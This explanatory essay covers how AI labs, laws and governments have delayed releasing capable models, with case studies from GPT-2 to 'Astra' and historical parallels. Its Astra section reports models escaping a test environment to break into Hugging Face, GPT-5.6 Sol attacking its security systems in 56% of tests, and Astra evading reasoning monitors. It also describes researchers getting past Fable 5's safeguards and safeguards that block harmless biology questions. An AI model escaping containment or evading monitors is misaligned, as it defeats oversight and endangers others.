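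Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop anything. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity, have AI search the logs for threats and run ambitious security projects. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which any developer that meets the threshold should be able to argue that even the best-resourced attackers could not steal and misuse its models. This would probably require security at about RAND's level 4, which Anthropic has not promised to reach unilaterally.

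Anthropic must delay only if one of the two competitive situations in its policy applies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are so close behind or ahead that Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. It probably also lacks strong evidence about every competitor's precautions. So although Anthropic has declared the threshold met, its policy probably doesn't require it to hold anything back.

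### Promises without an exception for competitors

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for a company whose competitor has gone ahead. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign.

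Each company sets its own thresholds, though, and nobody can punish one that breaks its word. A company can comply with the commitments by deciding that a risk is tolerable because rivals pose the same risk. The competitor clauses in later frameworks therefore weaken the promises the companies made in Seoul without openly contradicting them.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a very different competitor clause. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for safety. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

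If competing labs honoured such a clause, the leader could take its time, which would solve much of the problem of holding back a capable system. But OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor shares its values, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. In 2026 the leading labs say that transformative AI may be close, and several of them describe themselves as careful, yet OpenAI has not offered to stop competing with any of them.

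OpenAI made a newer promise in response to Mills's report, saying that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Rivals can't tell from this how long a release might be delayed or who could shorten the delay. As a test of such statements, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a lab should be able to name the person who can stop a system, and show that somebody has used that power or tested it in front of independent observers.

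### Letting outsiders watch

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and by November Anthropic had begun working with its first evaluators.

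Evaluators embedded in each lab could make conditional promises much more useful. Anthropic must match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence of what those precautions are, and the evaluators could supply that evidence. They would also notice if a lab was using a system throughout the company while claiming to hold it back.

The evidence so far shows that much depends on what evaluators may publish. METR spent part of the autumn studying how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, with unusually wide access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, a reasonable aim for a lab trying to protect its lead. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about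 risk and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check its reasoning.

Evaluators also cannot stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most labs, outsiders can only ask, warn or publish. They suggest that labs could later sign contracts giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system. Such a contract would address the sixth premise directly, because the lab could no longer release its system just by rewriting its own policy.

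### A waiting period and an accord

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts at 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days.

The shorter wait makes sense for a company acting alone. If a lab is one or two months ahead of its closest rival, 60 to 90 days is at least as long as its whole lead, while 14 days is between a quarter and a half of it. The lab would actually lose less time than this in both cases, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model. But 14 days is very little time to discover that a model is dangerous. The wait also restricts only the model's use in improving later ones, so Anthropic could still release it to customers.

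Accounts differ on what else Anthropic has promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Parekh's summary of the same essay by Amodei mentions the 14 days and the delay in pretraining, but no pause in releases. A delay in pretraining postpones a future system but leaves Anthropic free to release the ones it already has. In October, Anthropic said it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

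The broadest American agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported at the end of September that six companies had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the White House meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

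None of these measures would by itself delay a release. The accord could still help a lab hold back a system, because audits of all the leading American labs would let each one see whether the others were being careful, but it does not address developers in China.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a lab keep its own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it protects unreleased weights. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

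A developer may change its framework, however, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can therefore avoid a penalty by withdrawing a promise before breaking it. If it breaks the promise without withdrawing it, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a three-month hold cost Anthropic more than $80 million a day, or $1 million in less than 20 minutes.

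New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally passed a version that banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California's approach and has no such ban.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce the models' risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion based on 2026 revenue, if its fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's. The duties mainly apply to models that a company places on the European market. Some begin before release, but most might not apply to a model that a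 lab used only for its own research.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Does it reach unreleased systems? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed, including Z.ai | Yes, including development | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Possibly, through internal controls | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above set levels of computing power and revenue | Yes, including extensive internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
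| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering powerful general-purpose models in the EU | Partly | Up to 3% of revenue, and withdrawal orders |
| Amodei's waiting period | Frontier labs in the US, if Congress adopts it | Yes, for AI research | Not yet decided |

California's and Europe's laws also bind a lab's American rivals, and Europe's covers Chinese companies that offer their models there. None of the three laws requires a lab to keep a system off the market for a fixed time. A lab could release a system it had meant to hold back and still comply with all three, provided it assessed the risks and published the required documents.

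In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for stronger government powers. Labs would have to submit powerful models to outside testing for dangers involving hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Because the rules would apply to every lab, none would lose customers to a less careful American rival by holding back a dangerous system.

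He also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they complied with it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees on both points but adds that liability is not enough on its own. A lab that caused a disaster big enough to bankrupt it would pay for only a fraction of the damage, so the threat of lawsuits is least effective at discouraging the worst risks.

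### Why labs cannot simply agree to wait

The leading labs could try to bind one another without a new law by signing a contract to hold back systems above a certain level of capability, but in the United States that contract could be illegal. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal without weighing their benefits. Prosecutors can seek large fines, and customers who lost money can sue for three times their losses. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

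A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to hold back systems together. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A court might weigh the benefits of a joint hold more generously than those of a price agreement, but few companies would want to test this in court.

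Without an agreement of this kind, each lab may still decide independently to hold back a system, even if it expects others to do the same. Labs can usually share safety research, report dangerous flaws to one another and help write technical standards. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, and that right protects the staff petition for a slowdown and any joint appeal by the companies. Labs can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

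Anthropic's competitor clauses fit within these limits, because a published policy that responds to what others do is not a contract with them. The legal risk grows if executives privately discuss release dates or assure each other that they will wait. Yet those assurances are what a lab would most want before giving up a quarter's growth. A law requiring every lab to wait would remove that risk, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But it would not apply to a developer abroad that published its weights for anyone to download.

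## AI systems that were held back

Labs held back capable systems years before they had safety frameworks or laws to obey. Seven cases have enough public detail to compare. The lab chose to wait in five of them, and the US government intervened in the other two. The important facts in each case are why the public could not have the system, who could use it in the meantime, how long the restriction lasted, what rivals did and what ended it.

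### Three early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. A few research groups got access to larger versions, which OpenAI then released in stages. On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

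Google announced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but worried that it would give false or offensive answers. Staff could use it, and from August 2022 some members of the public could try a few restricted demonstrations. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted a release and left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, to its first public users on 21 March 2023, 22 months after announcing LaMDA.

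Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research but did not release it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race to build more capable systems. Claude went on sale on 14 March 2023. Anthropic explained at the time that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

ChatGPT was a major reason two of these holds ended. Google gave up its caution because ChatGPT had shown how much people wanted a chatbot. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid starting a race, and it lost that reason for waiting once ChatGPT was out and the race was under way.

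### Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI held back GPT-2 without knowing what harm it could do. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, which was based on a specific danger. If Anthropic had released the model, anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic had examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

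No commitment required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains in a footnote that the decision did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A lab can therefore hold back a system that its safety framework would let it sell.

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that it wanted defenders to fix important software before other developers had similar models, and that it needed time to build safeguards that would block the model's most dangerous answers. It named 11 launch partners, including Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It restricted them to cybersecurity work and offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start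 was somewhat longer than the public dates suggest.

According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute soon found the two models comparable at hacking. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview in response. On 22 May it still maintained that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such models. It did not say whether it doubted that GPT-5.5 was as capable or thought OpenAI's safeguards were too weak.

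Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. It had planned to test new safeguards on a weaker Opus model first, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The launch came nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first got access to an early version.

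Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards crude because it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. It accepted that they would also block many harmless questions, including most of those about biology and chemistry. Pressure to release soon therefore left large gaps in what the product would answer, which the company could narrow later, but did not necessarily make the product more dangerous.

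Ordinary customers still cannot use the hacking abilities, but since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work.

### What the partners did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in the project's first month. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's previous best model.

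Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found the 23,019 suspected flaws mentioned earlier, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Human experts, most of them at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

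These figures come from early in the process and probably miss some repairs. Software companies usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. The nine-week hold was therefore shorter than the time usually allowed to fix a single flaw.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, businesses used it to fix over 2,100 flaws. Much of the useful work evidently depended more on people with the time and authority to change the code than on the best model. If Anthropic's aim was to let the owners of important software repair it, the nine weeks helped large companies like Mozilla a great deal and volunteer projects much less.

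### The order to withdraw Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 point out software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was no reason for alarm, because less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though other researchers could easily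 check it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts. The letter the company received did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no lab could release anything new.

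During the suspension, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. According to DW, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed conditions Anthropic had accepted, such as looking for security risks and fixing them. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to share what it learns about attempts to get past its safeguards.

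Anthropic wanted to sell the model and could not, so this was not a case of a lab holding back a system. It does show that a government can stop an American lab within hours, which no board, trust or outside evaluator has yet done. The government's order was also blunt, because it was aimed at foreigners but took the model away from American defenders too.

### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests had placed GPT-5.6 below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking.

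OpenAI agreed to a request to stagger the release of its most powerful model. It opened a preview to a small group on 26 June and gave everyone else access on 9 July (Notebookcheck, 2026). The request delayed the full launch by at most 13 days. The delay may have been much shorter, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

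The delay falls somewhere between a voluntary hold and a government order. OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and no order required it, but the government had just switched off a competitor's best models, so refusing would have been risky. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such reviews the long-term default because they keep the best tools from developers and defenders who need them. It accepted this one as the fastest route to a full release.

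Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan saw the two interventions as an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no way to appeal. An executive order of 2 June had told government agencies to set up a voluntary process for labs to give them up to 30 days' early access to a new model, but that process did not exist yet. A fixed 30-day wait would let a lab plan ahead, which it cannot do when a letter arrives on a Friday evening.

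In June the government dealt with American labs one at a time, though it could have made them all wait at once. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was unavailable, and Anthropic then had Fable 5 back on sale for eight days before GPT-5.6 became available to everyone. Neither lab lost much ground to the other, partly by luck.

The government could not make Chinese developers wait. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former chief AI adviser, warning against departing from the strategy of beating China through innovation. The article also mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. These results are hard to reconcile with the official British and American tests, which put the best Chinese open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2, about four months behind on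 hacking. If those tests are right, a delay of two or three weeks did not let Chinese developers overtake their American competitors.

### Astra

OpenAI voluntarily delayed Astra in August. A White House official told Axios that the company had also voluntarily informed the government of its plans. OpenAI acted partly because of an incident it had disclosed in July, in which other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It was therefore worried about what Astra might do unprompted as well as what criminals might do with it.

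While Astra was unavailable to the public, OpenAI's staff could use it only for work that met the stricter security rules. On 18 August, a significant amount of training and testing was still on hold until engineers could move it into better-protected systems. OpenAI moved safety research first. The company also planned to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

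OpenAI grew more certain during the extra weeks that Astra was dangerous. On 7 August it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and by 1 September it was convinced that Astra had them. In one expert-led test, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway because it believed that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough.

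OpenAI described several of these safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Separate systems watch the model's reasoning and actions, and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.
- Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities at first, with access for other defenders to follow.

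OpenAI also tested whether the model would repeat what had happened at Hugging Face by giving models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

However, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious, though it thought the model still struggled to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Astra's monitoring systems rely partly on reading that reasoning, so OpenAI released the model with a known weakness in one of its main protections.

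OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users began to receive it the next day, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so nobody outside the company knows how much later this was than planned. Some of the 27 days went into training that Astra might have needed anyway, so the hold may have been shorter.

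Among OpenAI's competitors, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Google and Meta updated their leading models in the same week. None of these models seems to have matched Astra. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra appeared to beat Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI had published. OpenAI could thus delay its model for almost four weeks and still launch it as the strongest on sale, though it could hardly have been sure of this in early August.

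### How long the delays lasted and what ended them

For every system except the first Claude, the table shows the time from the announcement of the system, or of its delay, to its first broad release. Anthropic did not announce the first Claude until it was ready to sell it.

| System | Who decided | Length | First comparable rival on general release | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
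| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Almost 9 months | Copy by two graduates, 11 weeks before the end | No strong evidence of misuse |
| LaMDA | Google | 22 months | ChatGPT, 16 weeks before the end | ChatGPT's success |
| First Claude | Anthropic | About 10 to 12 months | ChatGPT, 15 weeks before the end | A smaller gap to public models |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 9 weeks | GPT-5.5, 7 weeks before the end | New safeguards, in Fable 5 |
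| Fable 5 | US government | 19 days | None | A new classifier and promises to the government |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | Fable 5, 8 days before the end | The end of the preview |
| Astra | OpenAI | 27 days | None | New safeguards |

Labs chose to hold back five systems, and rivals matched four of them before the holds ended. The fifth, Astra, went unmatched only because its hold was so short. The other four holds continued for 7 to 16 weeks after a rival caught up. These delays don't necessarily show that the labs were determined to hold back, because in 2022 Google and Anthropic still had to turn their models into products. Mythos Preview is better evidence of determination because its partners were already using it through Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, so the company could have opened it to everyone within days of GPT-5.5's launch.

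The delays of 2026 were far shorter than the early ones, probably in part because the leading labs are now much closer together and have far more revenue at stake. The purpose has also changed. A lab can tell when its classifiers block a particular kind of request, whereas Google had no clear test for when a chatbot was polite and truthful enough.

These cases provide almost no evidence about holds of a year or two, which is how long Amodei wants for safety work. No lab has tried holding back a system of the current kind for that long. Google held LaMDA back that long only because its competitors had not yet shown that such a product would sell.

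Five cases provide little evidence, even about short holds. No one is known to have stolen the weights of any of these systems during its hold, but if each hold had carried a 45% risk of theft, there would still be about a 5% chance of no thefts across all five.

The public also knows only about the systems that labs chose to talk about. Mills's sources described powerful unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of those may have been on hold for longer than anything in the table. Labs may also have planned to hold a system back and then dropped the plan when a rival released something similar, which would leave no trace.

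### Publicity and computing power

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also a good way to advertise it. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this in 2019. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the programme for Mythos Preview "a fantastic PR move". He objected that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that the company would not release details. His *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) added that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from its user.

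Schneier is right that outsiders could check very little. Anthropic had a legitimate reason for secrecy, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but secrecy would also hide any exaggeration. His complaint about repairs is fair for the open-source projects but less fair for partners like Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws. The UK institute's independent tests showed that the capability was real. GPT-5.5 soon matched it, so Anthropic's lead was short, but that doesn't mean the danger was invented.

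OpenAI also had something to gain. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue. A model officially rated "critical" at hacking is easy to sell to defenders. But dramatic warnings also hurt labs commercially. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone his down. Publicity may have influenced how the labs described these holds, but Astra's later success against the UK institute's Zero Energy network confirms that there were real dangers.

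A shortage of computing power is a more plausible rival explanation, at least for Mythos Preview. Once partners had used their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what it later charged for Fable 5. This suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. The free credits were worth $100 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, so the partners needed only a small part of its computing power, whereas millions of customers might have needed more than it had. Even with Fable 5, Anthropic planned to remove the model from subscribers' plans after two weeks and restore it when there was enough capacity.

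A lab could well have both reasons, and then it would lose less revenue by holding the system back than it seems to, because it could not have served those customers anyway. But scarce computing power does not explain the form the restrictions took. A company short of machines can raise its prices or limit how much each customer uses. Anthropic instead limited its partners to security work, and Fable 5 passes questions about hacking to a weaker model however much the customer pays. These handoffs are too rare to save much computing power.

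## Technologies withheld in other fields

No AI lab has tried to hold back a current system for two years, but governments, companies and scientists have withheld other technologies for much longer. Some of these holds ended when somebody else made the same discovery. Others ended because a fellow scientist refused to keep quiet, spies or thieves took the secret, or a less cautious company sold what another had shelved.

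### Discoveries that other people repeated

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970, James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ proved in an internal report that this was unnecessary in principle if the recipient took part in the encryption. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a second one two months later, according to Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the product.

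GCHQ kept all this secret. In June 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, presented the same general idea at a conference. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis judged a month later that the two had little idea how to make it work. They found a way within about another month. In October an NSA official concluded in a memo that the secret was out, and in April 1977 three researchers at MIT described essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA.

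GCHQ's head start was almost six and a half years for the idea and almost three and a half for Cocks's method. The agency did not acknowledge the work until December 1997, and by then outsiders had gone further by developing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that these had never occurred to the British team.

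Differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. An attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a known way, gets them encrypted, and studies how the difference changes as the cipher scrambles them. Parts of the calculation for these differences don't depend on the secret key, so some patterns are predictable. With enough pairs that follow such a pattern, the attacker can work out the key. An IBM team knew the technique by 1974 and used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that IBM kept its design reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened America's advantage in cryptography.

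Other researchers began to find parts of the technique in 1988 and published it in 1990. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack that breaks a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a PC. It also breaks versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key, but the real cipher has 16. Biham and Shamir later found an attack on the full cipher, but it requires the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice.

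This hold lasted about 16 years and largely achieved its purpose, because IBM had used the discovery defensively long before attackers could learn about it. But IBM's silence also made many people suspect that DES had a hidden weakness. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a similar advantage when it restricted Mythos Preview. That was much harder, because IBM had to strengthen a single cipher before anyone used it, while Anthropic's partners had to repair a vast amount of software already in use.

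### How often other people find the same flaw

Software flaws provide better statistics on rediscovery than a few famous inventions do. RAND obtained records of 207 flaws, and the tools for exploiting them, from a private group that collected them between 2002 and 2016. According to Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, other people found and published 0.87% of the flaws the group was keeping in a typical 90-day period, 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

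Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate among more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers. Of these, 12.7% had been found independently by at least two parties. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

The two studies measure different things. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public, so it could not count those that a hostile government had also found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws, which may be easier to find than those a spy agency collects. People in the trade also doubted that flaws last as long as RAND found. A seller of such flaws told Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year.

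All these figures predate AI models that search for flaws, and rediscovery now seems to be much faster. In an online discussion among open-source developers in spring 2026, Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws while developers were still privately preparing a fix. Greg KH (2026), who works on the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicate reports within a few days. Bagnall (2026), of the file-sharing project Samba, estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of its genuine security flaws more than once. These are impressions from three projects, not measurements, but they suggest far more rediscovery than the less than 1% in 90 days that RAND found.

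Experimental results are more mixed. The security company AISLE tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that its own AI systems had discovered. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) report that the best model found 65 of them (68%) in four attempts, and that all ten models together found 85. However, the researchers told the models which files to examine, which removes much of the work. The models also did worse on code written in C, which much basic infrastructure uses, than on web applications. In C, the best model found 62% of the flaws and a typical one found 31%.

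In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) obtained a much lower rate with six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, all in C code. They gave each of three models three attempts at each flaw and specified which files to examine. Only six of the 54 attempts succeeded, five by GPT-5.5 and one by a Claude model. No model found the flaw in OpenBSD. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Opus 4, which was a year old. The results therefore probably understate what the best models of the time could do. Still, they suggest that a withheld system may find some flaws that rivals' models will miss for a while, even if those models find many others within days.

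### A laboratory that would not wait

By early 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. He had worried about this for years and had already persuaded Britain to keep his 1934 patent on chain reactions secret, which, according to *Restricted Data*, remained unpublished until 1949.

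Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews. By mid-March 1939, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had independently found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot's group published its result. The Columbia physicists asked their journal to delay their papers, and on 31 March Szilard and a colleague proposed that Joliot delay publication too. Under their plan, researchers would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists, an American group in Washington and the editor of the main American journal were willing to help.

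Joliot's group had several reasons to refuse:

- It believed in open science, and expected the results to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- It doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which seemed to come from two refugees without much standing.
- If somebody else published first, it might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power.
- An American press release wrongly suggested that a group in Washington had already announced the discovery.

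Joliot replied that he would publish, and the Columbia group gave up after holding back its papers for less than a month. Szilard had wanted the group to continue without Joliot. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to join, because Columbia could read his results but he could not read Columbia's. Szilard did not persuade his colleagues. The same advantage would help an AI lab that keeps quiet while its rivals publish. Joliot's next paper, on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, and both countries started official research.

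A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy absurd but kept the result to himself at the request of George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never managed to get enough of. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to bombs. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuade American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled which ones appeared.

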